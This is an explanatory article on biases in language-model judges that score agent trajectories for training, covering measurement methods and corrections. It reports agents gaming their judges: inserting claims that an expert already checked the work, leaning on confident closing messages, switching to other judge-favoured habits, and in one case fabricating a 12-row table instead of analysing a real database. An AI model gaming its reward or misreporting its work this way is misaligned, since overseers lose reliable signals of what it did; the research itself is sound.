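| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned by the note | Range across the five kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 36–48% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 6–48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 12–77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 3–27% |

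Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note but changed the largest share of its correct verdicts with it. The highest figure, 77%, is based on only 47 verdicts. A much weaker note, whose writer admitted to only skimming the run, still overturned 8% of correct verdicts. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between repeated judgments, which taking the majority of three doesn't fully remove.

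In four of the five kinds of task, false claims of failure overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than false claims of success did. In web research, the shares were 53% and 14%. The exception was software bugs, where false claims of failure overturned 21% and false claims of success overturned 36%. A judge that approves too many runs when it sees no such claims can therefore still be easily persuaded to reject good ones.

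The source and position of the note also mattered. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 marked which types of error a failed run contained. When a note claimed that all the listed types were present, Sonnet marked about 80% of the types it had previously left unmarked if the note was attributed to an expert, and 38% if it was attributed to another language model. With another version of the expert note, the figure was 77% when the note was in the judge's instructions and 43% when it was inside the trajectory. Notes inside the trajectory matter for training because an agent writes part of its own trajectory and could learn to include claims that someone has already checked its work.

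### What happened to the search for evidence?

When the note changed a Claude judge's verdict for the worse, the judge had usually found the right evidence and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the note. Brown and colleagues had three language models compare each changed verdict with the same judge's run without the note. They attributed 75% of Opus's harmful changes and 67% of Sonnet's to this kind of over-trust. In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had correctly copied all 200 customer records into a database, but marked the run as a failure because an expert had reportedly found that it didn't succeed.

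The other two judges more often stopped too early or invented a reason to agree with the note. A worse search explained 23% of the harmful changes across all four judges, but 11% for the two Claude models. Language models assigned these categories, so the exact shares are uncertain.

In one example of a worse search by the judge, an agent that was supposed to analyse a company's employee database made up a 12-row table instead. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, found the real table of 300,024 employees and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note that the work was complete, it made 11 calls, never counted the rows in the real table and scored the work 95.

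The note overturned more verdicts in runs where the judge took more steps for both Claude models, but fewer for the two open models. The correlations were weak, between −0.27 and +0.23. Brown and colleagues didn't control the number of steps, and difficult cases may both require more checking and leave more room for doubt, so the result doesn't show that further checking causes the bias.

### Does access to evidence remove the bias?

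These results refute the claim that access to evidence removes the bias, but they don't show whether it reduces the bias, because every judge in the main comparison had tools. Brown and colleagues suggest that the note may sway judges less when the work is easier to verify, as with software bugs, where the judge can run tests. On those tasks, the note overturned only 3% of Sonnet's correct verdicts and 12% of Qwen's, which fits the suggestion, but it overturned 37% of Opus's and 36% of GPT-OSS's. Sonnet had also produced the software trajectories, so its low rate may reflect a bias toward its own work.

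It is also debatable how much of this is confirmation bias. If a judge reaches the right conclusion and then defers to an expert, its own beliefs have not distorted its reading of the evidence. As with earlier scores, a judge can reasonably give the note some weight, but it should give the note much less once it has checked all 200 records.

One case without a note looks more like a content effect. An agent claimed that a film director had included *Fanny and Alexander* in a published list of favourites. The website blocked the judge from seeing the list, and it accepted the claim partly because the film was well known. When a note said the run had failed, the same judge found an archived copy of the list, saw that the film was missing and correctly rejected the run. In about a third of the wrong verdicts that a note corrected, the judge made a decisive new check like this one. So an outside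 opinion can improve a judge's search when it challenges what the judge would otherwise assume.

In training, a note might come from a cheaper model that screens trajectories first. Suppose this model wrongly flags as failures 40% of successful runs that take an odd route and 5% of successful ordinary runs. Suppose also that the main judge would accept all of these runs without the flags. If it follows a wrong flag 43% of the time, as Opus did with the expert's false claims of failure, it rejects about 17% of the odd successes and 2% of the ordinary ones. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the odd successes earn about 0.15 less on average than the ordinary ones, even though the main judge could have checked every order itself.

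## How can the bias be measured in the judge and in the trained agent?

A developer needs two experiments to measure an inherited bias. The first is to change an irrelevant feature of a trajectory and see whether the judge's score changes. The second is to compare an agent trained on the judge's scores with one trained on correct rewards. Both are needed because a judge's bias may cancel out in training, and an agent can pick up an odd habit even from a perfect judge.

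### Mirrored pairs for the judge

A developer can test whether a confident closing message sways a judge by copying a recording of an agent buying a phone case and changing only that message. If the edit changes an action instead, the later screens may have to change too. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) solved this by replaying the edited actions in a fresh copy of a simulated environment.

A judge's answers vary from call to call, so some verdicts would change even without an edit. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent each original prompt twice and each edited prompt once. They then calculated the excess:

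excess = share of verdicts that change with the edit − share that change on repetition

On a set of ordinary user questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9.3% of its verdicts when it repeated the same judgments, and GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.8%. If an edit changed 12% of each model's verdicts, that would exceed the repetition rate by only 2.7 points for Haiku but by 10.2 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

An excess could still be due to chance. If the edit has no effect, the labels "repeat" and "response to the edit" can be swapped between the judge's later answers. Lukassen and colleagues shuffled these labels 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data gave an excess as large as the real one. They called an excess a bias only if its 95% interval lay above 5 verdicts in 100.

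A neutral edit is a useful control. Lukassen and colleagues added notes about the identity of one of the assistants, for example that it was a refugee, and tested them on decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The median excess was 3 verdicts in 100, but a neutral note calling the assistant a software engineer had a median excess of 4, so the models were probably reacting to the presence of a note rather than to the group it named.

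For training, the direction of the change matters too. An edit that changes five of 100 verdicts from failure to success and another five from success to failure has an excess of 10, but leaves the average reward the same. The developer should also report the average score with the feature minus the average score without it, which estimates the b in the earlier formula for judge bias. Counting changed verdicts can also miss shifts in a judge that gives probabilities. In several of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the typical decision model moved its probability by more than 0.10 but kept the same verdict on 19% to 24% of prompts. If a developer uses those probabilities as rewards, the agent can learn from such shifts.

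The developer should also test successful and failed attempts separately. Suppose the confident message raises the share of successes that the judge accepts from 90% to 92%, and the share of failures from 10% to 30%. On an even mix of the two, the average shift is 11 points, but nearly all of it comes from accepting more failures, which rewards the wrong behaviour.

### Current judges on twelve bias tests

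Lukassen and colleagues ran twelve tests on seven language models that chose the better of two answers. Their edits to the answers included swapping their order, adding a fake citation, padding one with redundant text, and rewriting one in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. In one test, they broke the reasoning in the better answer, which should have changed the verdict, so the excess for that test counts verdicts that wrongly stayed the same.

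The last two columns of the table show how often each model picked the better answer to mathematics and science questions, before and after the researchers padded an answer or changed its tone:

| Judge | Average excess per 100 verdicts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11.3 | 94% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.7 | 96% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9.7 | 98% | 81% |
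| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9.3 | 97% | 84% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.6 | 97% | 83% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 8.7 | 99% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.0 | 86% | 81% |

The median for the five models from 2026 was 9.7, slightly worse than GPT-4o's 8.7. The newer models had largely lost their bias toward an answer's position. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older models. But they reacted to emotional tone and fake citations at least as strongly as the older models did. All five also penalized padding, so adding redundant text to the better answer often made it lose.

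Despite its low average, GPT-4o picked the better answer on the ordinary user questions 65% of the time, compared with 72% to 80% for the 2026 models. This fits the argument by Dentella and colleagues that less bias doesn't always mean better decisions.

The results also show why a test should add each feature to the better answer and the worse answer in turn. Adding a fake citation to the worse answer raised the typical decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, because the model was biased against answers with the citation. Accuracy fell to 41% when the better answer had the citation, so a test that added citations only to worse answers would have made the bias look like an improvement.

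Some of these reactions may be reasonable, because the citations were invented and some were implausible. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions for an earlier benchmark, and it may have made the answers less clear as well as more emotional. The paper that introduced that benchmark reports some checks, but Lukassen and colleagues added no human checks of their own. The tests also used written answers, so a developer would have to repeat them with agent trajectories.

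### Why detection rates mislead

Mirrored pairs test whether a judge ignores what it should ignore. A judge that never changes its verdict would pass, so the developer also has to test whether the judge detects real faults. A common method is to insert faults into correct runs and count how many the judge flags, but this count can include faults that the judge didn't actually detect.

Mohammadi showed this with a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. A script produced correct runs, and a program then made copies with one step changed, such as a refund issued without checking whether the customer was eligible. This gave 400 runs, of which 100 were clean and 50 had each of six kinds of fault. Nobody had to label them, because the program recorded what it had changed.

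Four of the six faults leave the agent's final reply to the customer unchanged. One judge, built on a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, received only the customer's request and this reply. Its input was therefore identical with and without the fault, so it couldn't have detected any of these four. It flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the kind of fault, but it also flagged many clean runs, including 13 of 17 ordinary full-price refunds.

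Mohammadi's remedy is to compare each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

For the four hidden faults, this is zero. Another kind of fault adds an invented sentence to the reply, such as a claim that the agent has cancelled a subscription. Here the judge could see the fault, and it flagged 25 of 50 faulty runs. The 50 pairs divide as follows:

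| | Clean run flagged | Clean run accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty run flagged | 15 | 10 |
| Faulty run accepted | 2 | 23 |

The judge flagged 50% of the faulty runs and 34% of the clean ones, so its paired discrimination is 0.16. Only pairs with different verdicts affect this result. The judge flagged only the faulty run in 10 of the 50 pairs and only the clean run in 2, which gives (10 − 2)/50 = 0.16. The 50% detection rate alone overstates the judge's ability to tell faulty runs from clean ones by a factor of about three.

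This measure is the earlier J = TPR + TNR − 1, calculated on matched runs. The judge accepts 66% of the clean runs and rejects 50% of the faulty ones, so J = 0.66 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.16. If the developer used its verdicts as rewards, an honest reply would receive only 0.16 more on average than the same reply with an invented promise.

The detection rate was also unstable. When Mohammadi ran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that serves it, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of the hidden faults. Its paired discrimination was still zero.

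When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 clean runs. When it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, its paired discrimination on these faults was 0.69, so the instruction mattered as well as seeing the steps. However, a smaller Llama model given the step-by-step instruction flagged 397 of the 400 runs, detecting 99% of the faults but also flagging every clean run.

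Even the successful judge rarely compared the reply with the evidence. It flagged an invented sentence about a voucher all eight times, but flagged the other three invented sentences only once in 42 runs. Inserted faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones. When Mohammadi had the Qwen model act as the agent, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. In a later run, the step-by-step judge flagged 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops the program had inserted.

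### Benchmarks of recorded trajectories

A developer can use human labels to test a judge on natural faults. AgentRewardBench (Lù et al., 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories of web agents from five sets of tasks. Experts recorded whether the agent succeeded, caused unintended side effects or repeated itself needlessly. The original study compared twelve judges but trained no agents.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer judges on 292 of these trajectories, 32% of which were successful. The judges were Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning. They received the list of steps and a shortened text version of the final page, but no screenshots.

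Between 77% and 89% of the attempts these judges accepted were real successes, but the judges accepted only 35% to 65% of all successes. These figures imply that each judge rejected about 90% of failures or more. The judges that Andrade and colleagues tested instead approved too many failures. The newer judges had no screenshots, so they may have rejected successes they couldn't confirm, but the models and prompts also differed. Developers should therefore measure a judge's strictness using the same evidence it will have in training.

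In Subramanian's tests, four judges recognized needless repetition well, with F1 scores of 84% to 90%, but side effects poorly, with scores of 27% to 34%. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases found, and reaches 100% only if both are perfect. The side-effect scores are uncertain because only 19 trajectories had side effects. If a judge misses an unwanted warranty in a phone case order, an agent trained on its scores has no reason to avoid adding one. A test for omission bias could also find no bias in such a judge simply because the judge never noticed the harm.

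The benchmark by Wang and colleagues provides 931 labelled trajectories from phone agents. When nearly all methods using GPT-5-mini misjudged a trajectory, the most common cause was that the judge relied on the last screenshot and missed an earlier success. The benchmark also shows that the best measure of a judge depends on its purpose. Across thirty judges, the F1 score for recognizing success strongly predicted how well a judge ranked agents (correlation 0.90). The share of accepted attempts that had succeeded didn't predict ranking ability at all, but it may matter more in training, where every accepted failure rewards the wrong behaviour.

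### A twin trained on correct rewards

The agent needs its own test, because testing the judge can't show what the agent has learned. The developer can compare two agents trained from the same starting model, with the same tasks, algorithm and settings. One learns from the judge's scores and the other from correct rewards. Providing correct rewards requires an environment in which a program can verify the result, such as a simulated shop with a known price list.

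The agent and its twin should receive rewards in the same format. If the judge grades the agent's attempts from 0 to 100 but the twin learns from yes-or-no rewards, the pass mark could itself make the twin seek or avoid risk.

A difference between the two agents could also come from the judge's random errors, which slow learning. To separate these causes, researchers can train a third agent on correct rewards after flipping some at random to match the judge's true positive and true negative rates. If only the agent trained by the judge develops a habit, the pattern of the judge's errors is the likely cause.

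The developer should train several agents with each kind of reward, because agents trained the same way can develop different habits. The developer should also compare agents at similar success rates. Otherwise, an agent that has learned less may look more cautious than it is.

### Choices that separate bias from lack of skill

To measure risk attitude, the developer can offer the agent a choice between a sure result worth 50 and a risky option that yields 100 with probability p and otherwise nothing. An agent trained on correct rewards should take the risky option when p is above 0.5. If the judge's score is the square root of the outcome, the sure result scores about 7.1 and the risky option scores 10p on average, so an agent trained by the judge should take the risky option only when p is above about 0.71. The two agents should choose differently when p is 0.6.

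Each agent should face the choice at many values of p, in shops it didn't see in training, with the odds shown on the page. The extreme values check skill. At p = 1 the risky route always yields 100, so an agent that still avoids it probably can't use that route or doesn't understand the odds.

To measure passivity, the developer can use the warranty box at checkout and vary both its starting state and what the user wants:

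| | Box starts empty | Box starts ticked |
|---|---|---|
| User wants no warranty | Leave it | Clear it |
| User wants the warranty | Tick it | Leave it |

As in OMIT's mirrored dilemmas, doing nothing is right in half of the cases. A passive agent makes more mistakes when it should change the checkbox than when it should leave it alone, while a careless agent may make mistakes in both cases. An agent that can't operate the box would also leave it alone, so the developer can check for this by telling the agent directly to tick or clear the box.

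Suppose the agent trained by the judge makes mistakes in 30% of the cases that require a change and in 5% of the others, a gap of 25 points. If its twin makes mistakes in 12% and 6%, the twin's gap is 6 points. The difference of 19 points estimates how much passivity came from the judge's scores. If each of the four percentages is based on 200 attempts, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points, so chance variation between attempts is unlikely to explain it. The standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, which the developer can estimate only by repeating the training.

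### The closest experiment so far

Wang and colleagues ran an experiment with many of these elements. They trained UI-TARS-7B, an agent that operates phones, four times with the same settings and changed only the source of the reward. One agent learned from a rule-based checker and the others from three judges:

| Source of reward | Agreement with human labels | Best success rate, easy tasks | Final success rate, all tasks |
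|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 25.9% |

The agents with more accurate judges generally did better. GPT-5.2 accepted fewer failures than Qwen, and the agent trained on its scores had a slightly higher best success rate, but the two agents were level at the end of training. The agent trained with the rule-based checker also had an advantage, because that checker graded all four agents in the final test. The reported computing time suggests one training run per reward, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

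This experiment helps fill the gap that Gupta and Joshi found in their survey. But Wang and colleagues measured only success rates, which can't show whether an agent became more reckless, more passive or just less skilled. Neither this experiment nor any study in that survey included the full comparison, though other researchers may have run it.

The experiment would require moderate resources for a research laboratory. Each training run by Wang and colleagues took about 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so five runs for each of the three kinds of reward would take about 1,500 hours. The judge's verdicts and the final tests would require additional computing.

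## Which corrections work, and what do they cost?

A developer can try to correct a judge's bias by changing its prompt, combining several judgments, adjusting the scores or training the judge differently. Most measurements of these corrections' effects come from judges of written answers, so a developer would have to check the effects again on agent trajectories.

### Warnings and deletions in the prompt

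The cheapest correction is to warn the judge. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to be aware of a named bias while they compared pairs of answers. One test concerned the bandwagon effect, the pull of majority opinion. The prompt claimed that most people preferred one answer, and in a separate call that most preferred the other. The table shows how often the model followed the claim both times:

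| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 52.4% | 21.4% |
| Asks for reasons | 36.8% | 16.5% |
| Warns about the bias | 26.0% | 14.2% |
| Asks what most people would answer | 95.5% | 25.5% |

The last prompt comes from crowdsourcing, where it is meant to reduce bias in human workers, but it made these models more biased. The warning did not reduce order bias either. GPT-4 chose whichever answer was in a particular position for 15.2% of pairs without the warning and 15.3% with it.

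Both models are old, but later results are also mixed. A warning only partly removed the effect of earlier scores, and some of the prompts tested on OMIT made omission bias worse. The developer also has to know which bias to name in a warning.

Deleting misleading information avoids this problem, because an earlier score can't sway a judge if it isn't in the prompt. An instruction to ignore irrelevant information depends on the judge recognizing that the information is irrelevant. When Sumita and colleagues added a plainly irrelevant fact, such as which fruit one assistant liked, it swayed the two models in less than 1% of pairs. The claim about the majority swayed them far more, probably because it looked relevant.

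Deletion costs nothing to run, but it can remove useful evidence. The shopping agent's closing message might contain the order number as well as a confident claim of success. A program could cut only the claim, but it might sometimes cut the wrong sentence.

### Averaging over orders and wordings

If the developer controls the source of a bias, the judge can see both versions. Suppose a purchase deserves a score of 0.60. Asking whether the agent succeeded raises the score by 0.15, and asking whether it failed lowers it by 0.15, after the developer converts the answer to the same scale. A confident closing message adds 0.10 either way:

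| | Asked about success | Asked about failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Effect of the question | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Effect of the confident message | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Judge's score | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Averaging over both wordings of the question removes the effect of the question but not the effect of the message. It would also leave agreement bias in place if the judge approves flawed work under both wordings.

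The two shifts cancel exactly only if they are equal and opposite on the scale the developer averages. Suppose one wording multiplies the odds of success by 4 and the other divides them by 4. A judge that should give a probability of 0.90 then gives 0.97 and 0.69, which average 0.83. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 0.90.

Averaging over wordings often adds little under GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean score already removes any shift shared by the whole group. Averaging helps more when the developer filters attempts by a fixed score cutoff, or when the wording affects some attempts more than others.

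Averaging over both answer orders helps with comparisons, but how much depends on the judge. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved the worse answer to first place and counted how many correct choices became wrong. This happened to 7.9% of correct choices for DeepSeek-R1, 45.8% for Qwen3-8B and 52.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested showed little of this bias. A second call with the order swapped, which doubles the cost of judging, is therefore more valuable with a small judge than with a strong new one.

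*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) has the model answer a question, consider the opposite framing, write guidelines for a fair answer and then revise its first answer. On questions about social stereotypes, this reduced the gap between framings by 92% and the overall bias by 93%, averaged over eight models. Earlier prompting methods often lowered the average bias without closing the gap. The method adds several steps to each answer.

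This result may not carry over to judges. The right answer to Lim and colleagues' questions is "unknown" under both framings, so a model can improve by choosing it more often. A judge that is asked about success and then about failure has to give opposite answers. OMIT's dilemmas also require opposite answers, and imagining the mirrored version of a dilemma increased the bias.

### Panels of different models

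A panel of judges can reduce biases that its members don't share. If a message's confidence changes three judges' scores by 0.20, 0.10 and −0.06, it raises their average by only 0.08. With yes-or-no verdicts, a feature that sways only one of three judges can't change the majority when the other two agree.

A panel of judges keeps any bias that all its members share. For example, a panel of the five 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested would still penalize padding. Choosing models from different developers isn't enough to prevent this. Whoever builds the panel has to measure each judge's bias on the same mirrored pairs and look for judges with biases in different directions. A panel of three also needs three times as many calls as a single judge, and a weak member can lower its accuracy.

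### Calibration against human labels

Calibration replaces each of the judge's scores with the average score people give to the attempts that received it. It can correct uneven use of the scale, such as the earlier judge's score of 60 for a wrong phone case that can't be returned. If people give that purchase 0, calibration changes the 60 to 0, so the agent needs a much better chance of success before it tries to buy.

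Calibration can't separate a good attempt from a bad one with the same score, which is why it barely helped the judge that Andrade and colleagues tested. It also doesn't remove the advantage of a confident message unless the developer estimates that advantage separately and subtracts it. And if the human labelers share the judge's bias, calibrating to their labels will preserve it.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the earlier formula gives the corrected score as (verdict − (1 − TNR)) / J. With a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, an acceptance becomes about 1.17 and a rejection becomes −0.5. Successes then average 1 and failures average 0, so the corrected scores give an unbiased estimate of the agent's success rate. The correction has no effect in GRPO, because GRPO's normalization cancels it.

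Human labels can also show when to trust a judge. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) describes an earlier framework, *Trust or Escalate*, in which the judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is high enough, and otherwise abstains or passes the case to a stronger model. The framework guarantees that these verdicts agree with people's at a chosen rate, but it works only for pairwise comparisons. In training, abstaining could create a new bias. If the judge abstained mostly on unusual routes, the agent would get few rewards for trying them.

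### A guarantee with added noise

Feuer and colleagues' own method, bias-bounded evaluation, needs no human labels. The developer takes a fixed set of cases D and makes random edits that shouldn't matter, such as new formatting. Each edit changes one case and gives a neighbouring set D′. The method adds random noise to the judge's scores, usually after shrinking them towards a central value. If M(D) is the resulting list of scores, the guarantee is

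Pr(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ

The bars denote the ordinary distance between two lists of scores. Therefore, the chance that a random edit and the noise together move the scores by more than τ is at most δ. The guarantee holds only for this set of cases and this way of generating edits, though it also covers unknown biases whose effects are no larger. In training, the policy keeps producing new trajectories, so the developer would have to keep remeasuring the judge's sensitivity.

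This method shrinks the differences between scores, which makes options harder to tell apart. Let Δ be the typical (root-mean-square) change that an edit causes in the judge's scores. The method requires τ to be greater than Δ·√(2/δ), which is about 14Δ when δ = 0.01. Suppose an edit typically moves a score by 1 point out of 10, and the developer wants τ = 0.5. The spread of the scores must then shrink to less than about 3.5% of its original size, so two purchases that were 6 points apart end up about 0.2 apart.

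The shrinking, not the noise, makes the scores less sensitive. The theorem sets only an upper limit on the noise, and less noise keeps the scores more accurate.

Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on a chat benchmark with 500 questions. The adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings. τ is 0.5 in the paper's abstract but 0.05 in its list of settings, so it is unclear how strict the tested guarantee was. Agreement with the original rankings doesn't show that the adjusted scores are more accurate, and Feuer and colleagues don't claim that they are.

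The method looks more useful for reporting how much to trust a ranking than for rewarding an agent, because shrinking reduces real differences and biases by the same factor, and GRPO would undo the shrinking when it divides by the standard deviation.

### Training the judge

Zhou and colleagues trained judges to resist twelve biases, including preferences for length, citations, confident wording and majority opinion. For most of these, they had GPT-4o write extra wrong answers with the favored feature, such as a subtly false answer with an impressive citation. They then used reinforcement learning to train judges that write out their reasoning to choose the correct answer. Judges that only output a number learned to score the correct answer above all the wrong ones at once.

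The table shows the share of correct choices that became wrong when the researchers introduced a bias. The comparison judges had similar training without the bias examples:

| Judge | Ordinary training | Training with bias examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdict | 20.7% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, number only | 33.3% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, number only | 31.2% | 9.3% |

These improvements are large, but they required eight high-end graphics processors and many calls to GPT-4o. Accuracy also fell by 1 to 3 points on the original pairs and by 3 to 4 points on JudgeBench, a harder general test. Results on other general tests were mixed. The twelve biases don't include omission bias, anchoring on earlier scores or a preference for risk.

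The judges may also have overcorrected. After training, all three were more accurate on the biased pairs than on the original ones (77.4% against 72.1% for the judge with written verdicts). In most of the tests, the irrelevant feature appeared in the worse answer, so a judge could do well by penalizing it. An agent trained by a judge that did this might learn to omit useful citations or justified confidence from its reports. A fairer test would also add the feature to the better answer.

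### Giving suspicious comparisons less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, leave the rater's choices unchanged and alter how much the reward model learns from each. The Bradley-Terry formula can include a number for how reliably the rater chooses the option with the higher reward. Horter and colleagues call it β, but it is written ρ here to distinguish it from the penalty weight:

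P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ρ(r(A) − r(B))))

At ρ = 0 the choice is a coin flip and provides no information. Developers usually use one value for all comparisons. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability D that a bias influenced a particular choice, then set

ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ sets the value of D at which to start distrusting a choice, and k sets how sharply ρ falls as D rises. With θ = 0.5 and k = 5.5, a choice with D = 0.9 gets ρ = 0.1 and one with D = 0.1 gets ρ = 0.9.

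Suppose raters choose a biased answer three times and the right answer once. If the two rewards start equal, each choice raises the chosen answer's reward by 0.5ρ. With ρ = 1 for every choice, the biased answer's reward rises by 1.5 and the right answer's by 0.5. With the adjusted values, the right answer's reward rises by 0.45 and the biased answer's by 0.15. Using the same lower ρ for every choice wouldn't help, because it only stretches the scale of the rewards.

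To test the method, Horter and colleagues turned a version of the dataset by Malberg and colleagues into pairs of answers, one biased and one correct, and simulated raters who often preferred the biased one. They fitted a reward model to these choices and trained a language model on the reward model's scores. The table shows how often the trained model answered new questions correctly. Before training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

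| Biased choices per correct choice | One ρ for all comparisons | Adjusted ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

This is better evidence than a test of the judge alone because it measures the trained model. But the gain depends on how reliably another model detects each bias. For the 21 biases it detected more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with using a single ρ. For the four it detected less than 55% of the time, the share rose by at most one point.

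The method also needed 20 labelled examples for each bias to reverse the detector's answers where it was systematically wrong. In a shopping trajectory, people may not know in advance which bias to look for. If the detector shares the judge's bias, it could give biased choices full weight.

### Can removing one bias strengthen another?

The main objection to all these corrections is that the agent may switch to another feature that the judge overrates. Suppose an agent can end equally good purchases with a plain message, a confident one or a long list of routine checks. The judge adds 0.10 for confidence and 0.08 for the list. If the agent starts with equal shares and the penalty weight β is 0.05, the earlier formula predicts that training produces 55% confident messages, 37% lists and 7% plain messages. If the developer removes the bonus for confidence, lists largely replace confident messages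 and rise to 71%, although the judge's average bias still falls by about a third.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted up to 8 points from its reward for every 100 tokens, to discourage long answers. The averages over four runs per setting were:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
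| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, but the model's stated confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty made the confidence less reliable.

However, this penalty was severe. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the same reward model scored better answers only about 9 points above worse ones on average, so 100 extra tokens could lower a score nearly as much as a bad answer would. Lamparth and colleagues also chose the size of the penalty instead of matching it to a measured bias. Shorter answers may be less accurate simply because they leave less room for reasoning. The experiment shows that a correction can do harm, but it is weaker evidence that an agent will exploit another bias after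 a well-measured correction.

The researchers also tested two published corrections on five reward models by having each model select the best of several answers. The first correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all questions. But among answers to the same question, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers on a chat benchmark, and all five favoured longer ones on mathematics problems. The correlation within a question matters more for GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task. The first correction improved the quality of the selected answers in some cases and lowered it in others, while the second improved it for four of the five models.

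Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by what happens to the trained policy:

| True reward | Other irrelevant habits stay the same | Another irrelevant habit changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that no test on a fixed set of recorded answers can reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the test includes the true reward of every answer. In their proof, the judge, the correction and the recorded answers stay the same, and only the policy at the start of training varies. The correction can then succeed with one policy and fail with another. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution.

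They recommend testing the correction on what the optimized policy produces, starting from at least two different policies and measuring at least correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). A quick version of this test skips training and has the corrected judge pick the best of many attempts. For agents, a developer could also measure requests for permission, unwanted side effects and the share of steps that change nothing, though the agent could still switch to a habit that nobody measures.

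### When should a developer leave a bias alone?

The effects of order and wording are easy to correct because equivalent versions should get the same verdict. Caution is harder to correct because the developer must first decide how much is right. Equal deductions make sense for the unwanted warranty, but a user may want extra caution before the agent deletes a file.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, since their method lets a language model discount people's actual choices. They defend the method by limiting it to situations in which psychologists have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is strong for errors in judging probability, where there is a correct answer, but weaker for caution.

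Removing caution can also expose another bias that it was offsetting. In an earlier example, an omission bias and a credit for visible progress cancelled out. If the developer removes only the omission bias, the agent becomes reckless and acts whenever the chance of success is above 33%, when the correct threshold is 50%. Similarly, a judge that misses half of all harmful actions but deducts twice the correct amount for the rest gives the right average deduction. Correcting the size of its deductions without improving its detection would halve the deterrent.

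### What to try first

For yes-or-no verdicts, a good first step is the two-call method, in which the judge describes what success looks like before giving its verdict. This method was tested on agents and reduces false approvals, but it needs one extra call and rejects some real successes. If the judge is clearly less confident about failures than successes, raising the threshold for "yes" takes less compute.

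For scores on a scale, the developer can start by deleting earlier scores and attempt numbers from the prompt, which is free. The developer can then compare a sample of scores with human labels, including serious failures to check the low end of the scale. With GRPO, leaving out the division by the standard deviation also limits the effect of small biases.

The developer can have the judge compare each pair of attempts in both orders and record a tie when its choices disagree. The developer can then use a small set of mirrored pairs to check whether the judge still favours longer or more confident attempts. Lowering ρ for choices that the detector flags as suspicious makes sense only once the detector has proved accurate on such pairs.
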